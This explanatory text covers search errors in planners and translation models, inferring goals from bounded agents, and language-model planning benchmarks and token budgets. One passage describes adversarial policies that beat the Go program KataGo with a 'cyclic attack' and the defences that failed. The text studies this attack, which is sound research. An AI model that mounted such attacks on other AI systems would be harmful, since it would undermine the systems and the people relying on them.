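A test can easily change two things by accident. A 60-second plan takes about twice as long to evaluate as a 30-second one, so in 0.2 seconds the planner would try only about 200 changes to the plan instead of 400. The engineer should keep the number at 400 and let the test run longer. If no single change to the planner helps, pairs are worth trying, since a longer horizon may be useful only with more computation.

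The third row suggests a local optimum, but the planner may also have been short of time, even though ten times the computation made no difference. Suppose one random change in 20,000 sends the plan through the hall. The planner then has a 2% chance of finding that route with 400 changes and an 18% chance with 4,000. The tenfold test would therefore fail 82% of the time, even though more time would eventually solve the problem. With 40,000 changes the chance is 86%, and when the engineer tries this, the robot turns right. (Tree search can need a much larger increase, as in the corridor of doors.)

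So the robot had too little time to plan and also started from a bad plan, and the engineer can fix either problem. Trying 40,000 changes would take 20 seconds but save only 18. The coarse route search takes a few hundredths of a second, so the engineer has the planner run it before each decision and start from whichever plan would take the robot less time. Before installing the new version, the engineer reruns other logged decisions with it, because a change that helps at this junction could make the robot's choices worse elsewhere.

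### When a better search gives worse results

Correcting a search error can expose an error in the objective. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reports a case from machine translation. The models in the study give each possible next word a probability, and a translation's score is the product of its words' probabilities. The usual search method, *beam search*, builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial ones at each step.

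Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search program that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Every added word lowers the score, so the program can safely drop a partial translation once its score falls below that of the best complete one so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The table shows quality as BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

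| Search | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy (one partial translation) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model scored an empty translation highest. The imperfect search had been hiding this fault, and a company that improved only the search would have ruined its product. The table also shows the tenfold test failing in practice. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10, but the share of sentences with search errors fell only to 53.6%.

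An empty translation can be the most probable one because a long translation's probability is the product of many word probabilities. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00004, which is lower than that of an empty translation with a probability of 0.0001. Banning very short translations doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still only 30% to 50% as long.

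Earlier researchers blamed the model when the most probable translation was empty. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on the rule of choosing the single most probable translation. Translations drawn at random from their models were rarely empty and matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, which suggests that the models were reasonable. They got competitive results by instead choosing the translation that was most similar, on average, to the others in a sample.

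*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and some of the training examples instead contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs. Each good translation is more probable than each bad output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But if a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, each of them is so improbable that one bad example in a trillion is enough to make a bad output the most probable.

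In tests by Yoshida and colleagues, an empty answer was the most probable output of the language model LLaMA-7B for 70.7% of prompts. For two versions trained further on complete answers, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The researchers also searched smaller translation and story-writing models for the most probable output of a fixed length. The results were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence, so the models did have good outputs, but bad ones had been more probable. This exact search was feasible only for outputs of up to 12 tokens (words or parts of words).

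The problem also depends on how many good answers a task has. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, where a sentence can usually be corrected in only a few ways. In translation, even a beam size of 500 missed the model's most probable output for more than 20% of sentences, and large beams lowered the quality. In grammar correction, beams larger than 10 always found the most probable output, and the quality levelled off instead of falling. Engineers can easily check any planner by plotting real results against search effort. If the plan's score improves with more search while the results get worse, they should look at the model and objective before giving the planner more time.

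### Go programs and learned estimates

Many planners score their options with a neural network that estimates how well each will turn out. Comparing two scores therefore tests the network as well as the search. Suppose one move has a 2-percentage-point better chance of winning than another, and the network's estimates typically have independent errors of 5 points. The network will then rank the moves in the wrong order about 39% of the time. Its error may be larger for the better move if that move leads to positions that were rare in training. Playing both options out many times and comparing the results is safer where possible, although the results also depend on how well the program plays the rest of the game.

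The attack on the Go program KataGo shows how badly a learned estimate can mislead a strong planner. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. This *cyclic attack* works even though amateurs can beat the adversary.

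The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that used no search. It won 95.7% of games when the same version used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against a slightly different version that used 10 million visits per move.

The rules of Go give KataGo an exact model and an exact objective, so errors in the model or objective did not cause these losses. More search helped, so at least some of the losing moves were search errors by the standard of winning the game. But people can learn to recognise the danger with almost no search, and a network that evaluated the rings correctly would probably need very little. Improving the network therefore looks like a better fix than adding visits.

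Defending Go AIs against adversarial attacks has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat them all. KataGo's developer had added examples of the cyclic attack to its training, which protected it from the original adversary, but a new one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. For another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could usually beat the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits. The adversaries generally won less often as their victims searched more.

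The third defence also tested one possible cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore have trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and cyclic attacks beat that too. They now suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself may never learn to judge these rings. If so, adding a few different opponents is not enough to correct the problem, because the defender in the nine-round experiment played 18% of its training games against an adversary and remained vulnerable.

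## Inferring a planner's goals from imperfect actions

We know KataGo's goal because its programmers wrote it in, but someone watching a stranger's robot, or another person, has to infer the goal from the actions. In *inverse planning*, an observer assumes a model of how the agent plans and works out which goals would make its actions likely. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* when the observer infers a reward function.

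### One detour, two conclusions

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(g | actions) = P(actions | g) × P(g) / [sum over all goals g′ of P(actions | g′) × P(g′)]

P(g) is the *prior*, the probability that the observer assigned to goal g before watching. P(actions | g) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with goal g would take these actions. The likelihood depends on how the agent plans.

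Suppose a cleaning robot leaves its cupboard. The observer gives a 90% probability to the kitchen (goal A) and 10% to the lift (goal B). The robot then turns into a side corridor, which is a detour for the kitchen. A near-optimal planner would make that turn with probability 0.02 under goal A and 0.6 under goal B. The probability of B rises to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.078 = 77%

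Now suppose the robot looks only three steps ahead. The corridor starts towards the kitchen, and the robot can't foresee that it bends away. The turn then has probability 0.4 under A and 0.5 under B, and the probability of B is 0.05 / 0.41 = 12%, only slightly above the initial 10%.

An observer who doesn't know the kind of planner can infer it together with the goal. If each kind is equally likely beforehand, the turn raises the probability that the goal is the lift to 23% and the probability that the planner has a short horizon to 84%. The detour is therefore mostly evidence about the planner's horizon, not its goal.

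### Why noise is a poor model of a short horizon

Most work on inverse planning has used the *Boltzmann model*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β × C(s, a, g)) / [sum over all actions a′ of exp(−β × C(s, a′, g))]

Here C(s, a, g) is the lowest total cost of reaching goal g if the agent takes action a in state s. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach the optimum. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses the model, applying it to the costs an agent would expect given its beliefs about its surroundings.

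From the depot, the delivery van's best total is 11 minutes through A and 10 through B. With β = 1, the model gives the turn towards A a probability of 27%. That is reasonable for a planner that slips occasionally, but not for one with a one-step horizon, which turns towards A every morning.

Suppose the observer gives a 1% prior to another explanation, that the driver wants to stop at a café at A. Under the Boltzmann model, each morning's mistake is independent, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.27^10, or about two in a million. After four mornings the observer thinks the café explanation is 66% likely, and after ten, more than 99.9%. An observer who knew about the short horizon would still think it 1% likely, since that planner turns towards A whichever goal it has.

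Fitting β to the agent, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does, would not correct the inference here, because no amount of noise makes the worse of two actions more likely than the better one. Even at β = 0, the turn towards A has a probability of only one half, and ten such turns still bring the probability of the café to 91%.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, raise a different objection, which is that the probability of an action in the Boltzmann model depends on how good the action is but not on how hard that is to work out. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and usually walks to it. In a second maze, where the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, the agent settles for the blue one. The Boltzmann model gives the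 same probabilities in both mazes.

### An agent that searches a little, acts and searches again

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the randomness into the planning instead of the acting. Their model agent repeats these steps:

1. Draw a search budget at random, counted in states to examine. (With their usual settings it averages about 38.)
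2. Search with a randomised A\*, which is most likely to expand the state with the lowest estimated total cost but sometimes picks another.
3. When the budget runs out, adopt the path to the last state picked, even if it stops short of the goal.
4. Follow that path, and go back to step 1 when it ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer's program keeps several hypotheses, typically ten per goal. Each consists of a goal and the partial plans made so far. After every action, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the plan's end, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal in advance.

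One of the test problems is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. In one run, the agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but can then no longer reach it. A method that assumes agents succeed would have to rule out the blue gem as the goal at that point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program concludes that the blue gem is the goal, because an agent with a small planning budget could easily have made that mistake.

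In a pilot study, eight people also guessed the agent's goal at intervals during ten such runs, six of which were suboptimal or failed. The program's probabilities correlated with the average human guess at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann-based method. When the agent turned back to fetch a second key in one run, people immediately stopped guessing the yellow gem. The Boltzmann method kept favouring it, because action noise makes an agent fairly likely to undo its own steps.

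The accuracy results are more mixed. The plain Boltzmann method did no better than chance in two of the four domains, mainly because it could not finish computing its policies, so these failures are weak evidence about the noise model itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore ran a second version that received the agent's full path in advance to guide its computation. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and three quarters of the agent's path.

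| Domain | Goals | Limited search: ¼ | Limited search: ¾ | Boltzmann, path known: ¼ | Boltzmann, path known: ¾ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 67% | 42% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 44% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 78% | 91% | 73% | 96% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 65% | 87% | 94% | 100% |

The limited-search model was ahead early in three domains and behind late in all four. It also had its own advantage, because the suboptimal paths came from the agent model that the program assumed. Three quarters of the way through paths from five real people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in block words. Assuming the wrong heuristic for the agent could cut accuracy in block words from 87% to 43%. But in the maze, accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the agents used a better heuristic than the program assumed.

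The method chooses among a finite list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) loosens this restriction for robots. It writes each hypothesis about a demonstrator's intent as a short Python program with subgoals and ordering rules, then tests the program against a planner that is imperfect at both choosing tasks and planning movements.

### Inferring how long an agent searched

Jacob and colleagues infer the agent's computation budget along with its goals. For each possible budget, their method computes how probable the observed action would be if the assumed planner had run for that long. With an anytime algorithm, a single run at the largest budget also produces the results for all the smaller ones, so testing every budget from 1 to 20 takes no longer than testing only a budget of 20.

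Jacob and colleagues first tried the method in mazes with five exits, on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's noise setting came out about the same for all five agents, so it didn't show which ones looked further ahead. The conditions were ideal because the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the rewards the method inferred for the exits, but some were probably unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random.

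The gains in prediction nearly vanished with human players. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method and a Boltzmann model were within a percentage point of each other. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it fitted a budget to each skill level, while a rival that fitted how widely the search explores predicted 43.8%.

In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. The method used these numbers only to group the games, not as a measure of thinking time, so the pattern suggests that the inferred budget reflects something real about search. However, everyone in these games was trying to win, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can distinguish an unusual goal from a small budget.

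An agent's memory can be limited as well as its computation, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) applies the same approach to this case, which earlier work had mostly left out.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these methods assume some family of planners. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could learn without that assumption, even if the observer knew exactly what the agent would do in every state. An explanation of the agent's behaviour pairs a reward function with a planner, which turns reward functions into policies. The pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the observed policy.

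Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behavior. Take a van that always drives through A and straight on, which takes 12 minutes. Its planner may have the goal of saving time but stop after checking one route. It may instead be a flawless planner with the goal of making the van late, since 12 minutes is the slowest route. Or it may ignore the reward and always choose this route, in which case the reward could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

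When several pairs of planner and reward fit the same actions, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest pair. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and shows that this doesn't help. Given the simplest pair, a short extra program can run its planner on its reward to get the policy. A few more lines can define a new reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Combining that reward with a planner that always takes the action with the largest immediate reward gives a new pair that fits the actions perfectly. The new pair's description is only slightly longer than the simplest pair's, but it implies that the agent never makes a mistake.

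The explanation we would consider correct may be much longer. For a human, it would have to specify how strong every bias is and when it applies, including how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim at length but present it as a conjecture.

It looks weaker for machines. The van's true planner might take a page of code, and every false explanation built from it adds a few lines. If each extra binary digit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, those lines make the false explanations much less probable, and the true pair of planner and reward could be the most probable. But one false explanation adds little more than two minus signs. It reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel,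 so the behaviour is identical. An assistant that believed this explanation would work to make every delivery as late as possible.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable planner, and that no observation can supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about what another person wants and where that person goes wrong.

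The most direct reply is therefore to assume a planner, as Zhi-Xuan and Jacob and their colleagues do. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner using demonstrations from many similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

An observer who makes a wrong assumption about how a planner chooses can mistake its errors for preferences. The hospital robot described earlier took a corridor with a predicted time of 69 seconds because its search missed a 53-second route past three people. An observer who assumes the search was thorough must conclude that the robot counts each person as at least (69 − 53) / 3 = 5.3 seconds of delay, when the true figure is 2. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a shopping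 example in which a customer has no way to judge the cheaper product on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this infers that the customer likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

Chan and colleagues simulated agents with several kinds of bias and had an observer treat them all as Boltzmann-rational. The observer's estimates of the agents' goals could end up worse than its prior. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also helped to assume that a short-sighted agent discounted the future heavily, when the agent actually planned only a fixed number of steps ahead.

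An observer with a correct model of how a planner works can even learn more about its goals from a flawed planner than from a good one. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible reward functions, a driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so an observer learned almost nothing. A driver that planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed. Watching that driver gave the observer about one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities.

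Hong and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of an agent's behaviour can ruin the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a contrived agent that departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They also proved a bound for agents whose choices respond smoothly to the reward, so that an action that becomes less likely as some reward grows never becomes more likely again as that reward grows further. For these agents, the squared error in the inferred reward is, on average, at most proportional to the error in the model.

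The resulting formula for an agent that discounts the future too much is too loose to use. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and an assumed discount factor of 0.99 where the true one is 0.9, it guarantees only that the model error is at most 900, when an error of 1 is already a large mismatch. The experiments are better evidence. In one, a program learned to imitate ten people playing a lunar-landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The closer the observer's model came to this imitation, the more accurately it located the landing pad the players were aiming for.

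*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that a wide class of planner models tolerates no error in the discount factor or in the agent's model of the world. The two results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, which is not generally true. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.98, a bonus of 980 for entering a room exactly cancels a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a step later, so together they don't affect what the agent does. With a factor of 0.99 they no longer cancel, and multiplying both by a million makes the difference enormous without changing the behaviour of the agent that uses 0.98. An observer can avoid this problem by considering only modest, simple rewards, but that requires another assumption.

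The 2024 paper also shows that a Boltzmann observer can have β completely wrong and still recover the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the assumption of perfect optimality, by contrast, is not robust to any misspecification. Of the two crude models, the Boltzmann model is therefore safer, except for an agent that keeps turning towards A.

### More situations, more time and a look inside

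Another possible reply is to watch the agent in varied situations. If the cleaning robot starts within three steps of both the kitchen and the lift, a short horizon no longer matters, and its choice shows which one is its goal. If an agent plans perfectly, observing it in enough different environments determines its reward, except for the reward's scale and zero point.

How well an observer can infer a planner's limits depends heavily on the situation in which the planner acts. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that pay to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then choose a path through it. The observer had to tell whether an agent planned one, two or three steps ahead. In a tree two levels deep, all three kinds of agent behaved alike, and the observer was right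 a third of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 60% of the time with three levels and 72% with six. When it also had to infer how many uncovered rewards the agent could remember, it was right 88% of the time with five levels. No tree was best on every measure, and a shallow one sometimes gave more information per reward uncovered.

These successes depend on a short list of candidate planners. The reversed planner with the reversed reward behaves exactly like the original in every tree and every building, so observing more varied situations cannot distinguish the two.

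Knowing the agent's time budget also helps explain its actions. If the robot stops taking the side corridor when it has ten times as long to plan, the detour was probably a failure of search. For people, time on the clock is only a rough guide to how much computation they do. In chess, the inferred budgets also rose with the opponent's strength, so players seem to think harder when they expect to need it. The inference also assumes that more planning brings an agent closer to its goal, which rules out a planner that does worse the longer it thinks. This assumption is mild, but it failed for the translation models that preferred empty output.

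Inspecting the mechanism reveals the most about a planner's goals, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about observers who see only behaviour. Even a partial view helps. The agents in Dubey and colleagues' trees have to click on a reward to see it, so their clicks show which options they examined before choosing. An agent that never looked at a branch can't have rejected it for what it contained. An engineer with the full program can read the objective and compare the planner's scores directly, as in the hospital robot's case.

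The code doesn't strictly rule out the reversed pair. A program that picks the route with the fewest minutes could be a good planner with the goal of saving time or a hopeless one with the goal of wasting it. Nobody would take the second reading seriously, but rejecting it requires an assumption about what planners are for, and Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need that kind of assumption.

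Inspection is also much harder when the planner is a trained network, because it has no line of code that states its objective. Its engineers know which reward they used in training, but if the robot in the junction example turns left twice, they can't read from its weights whether it prefers left turns or never found the better reward on the right. They can retrain it from another starting point or try it at new junctions, but then they are again inferring its goal from its behaviour.

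## Judging language models that plan under token limits

Large language models are also trained networks, and people now use them to write plans. Like the translation models described earlier, they give every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. A *decoding* rule then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit.

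Suppose someone describes the van's roads to a model and asks for the fastest route. After "drive from the depot to", the model might give A a probability of 60% and B 40%. After A, it might give the customer 70% and B 30%. Always picking the most probable token produces the 12-minute route every time, while drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities produces the 10-minute route 40% of the time. With either method, the model could also include a road that doesn't exist. A search program such as LAMA can't do this, because it builds plans only from actions that are possible in the current state.

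Training doesn't guarantee a good plan either. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, so a high probability means that a route is likely to appear in such text, not that it is fast. Later they usually reward correct answers to practice problems. This makes valid plans more common, but a reward for validity alone doesn't favor a 10-minute route over a 12-minute one, and there is no proof that the model will produce valid plans for problems outside the practice set. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long intermediate work before answering, can compare several routes and correct mistakes, but the comparison is also generated text and may contain errors.

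A cap on output tokens usually covers the intermediate work as well as the plan. Other budgets limit the number of attempts, the calls to outside tools (such as a program that runs code) and the elapsed time. A model that reaches its cap before it finishes may leave no usable plan, like a contract algorithm stopped early.

### Valid plans and short plans

PlanBench (2023), a common early test, has blocks world tasks with at most 5 blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Each model received the task in a formal planning language, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The program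 VAL then checked every plan step by step. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

To test how much the models relied on the meaning of words, Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360 | With random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
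| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches and collecting spanners. In the other six, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156. Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks is also small for a test with one attempt per task, since a model that samples at random might solve several more or fewer on a second run. The rise from 0 to 245 solved tasks across model generations is far too large to be due to chance.

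Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate work showed that it often identified four of the domains from their structure despite the random names, so similar tasks in its training data may have helped. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with the random names. It also used many more tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

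These scores count any valid plan. In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Suppose ten blocks stand in one tower and the goal is the same tower with the top block on the table. One move is enough, but the model's method takes nine moves to unstack the tower and eight to rebuild it. VAL accepts both plans. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) criticises earlier work on PlanGPT, a language model for planning, for reporting how many tasks the model solved but not the plans' cost or generation time.

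The classical planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory just to run.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two were the blocks world and a game of swapping two rows of checkers.

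The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples at each puzzle size and checked every move in a simulator. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a size that differed between models. Near that size, the models began to write less intermediate work, although they were mostly far below the token cap. Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, but the models still failed at about the same size. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out a long procedure, not just finding one.

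Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those instances as failures by the models. Lawsen also estimated that the Tower of Hanoi answer takes about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, which is over the cap. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give firm figures.

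Lawsen was right about the unsolvable instances. Shojaee and colleagues later limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the token cap can't explain most of the remaining failures. Lawsen notes that most models failed before nine disks, and the answer for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. In their response to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. Most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

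Occasional slips could produce much of this pattern. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each move right, it solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, treat such a sudden drop as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts, and say that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. But in this calculation, success collapses even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Slips at a constant rate don't explain why the models wrote less intermediate work on harder puzzles.

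Two later studies tested the token explanation directly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with 30,000 tokens and concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. It still struggled with about eight disks or more. Splitting the answer doesn't reduce the total number of moves, so occasional slips would still ruin most attempts. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

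The length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The solution is long but easy to find, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

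The two sides were partly testing different abilities. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out many steps reliably by itself, and they excluded tools because a model can use a tool without understanding the problem. Lawsen tested whether a model can state the procedure, which for the Tower of Hanoi is a short program that appears in many textbooks. Someone who needs the disks moved would let the model write and run the program. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* sided with Shojaee and colleagues but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

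Newer models have done better on some of these puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 failed at about 30 blocks in Apple's blocks world test. Corrêa and colleagues set 45 tasks with between 5 and 477 blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of them. The tests aren't quite comparable, because Apple told models to use the fewest moves, although its simulator accepted any valid solution. GPT-5 also wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for moving passengers by lift, so a long answer can be correct. But Utsho and colleagues found sudden drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle, in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

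*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system split the task into single moves and chose each move by a vote among repeated model calls. Suppose each call is wrong once in a thousand moves. With one call per move, the system would have essentially no chance of finishing. If five calls vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million moves, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. The same kind of model can fail at eight disks or succeed at twenty, depending on how many calls it may use and how a program combines their answers.

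### How success rises with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect on longer tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When the text became too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was correct.

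Larger token budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other areas, and newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In medicine, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

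On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so each equal gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. In its tests on two simulated networks that a model had to break into, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI combined its own data with 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. If a task would take a skilled person ten times as long, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete it was roughly five to ten times as high. A task that would take a person an hour needed millions of tokens.

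The token limit changes estimates of a model's *time horizon*, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger limit.

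### Failure at one budget and success at another

A model that fails under one token limit might succeed under a higher one. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that could finish with more tokens.

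The number of attempts matters in the same way. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10 failed attempts, it could be as high as 26%. A model with an 11% success rate would solve the puzzle about nine times in ten if it had 20 independent attempts and a program to pick out a correct answer.

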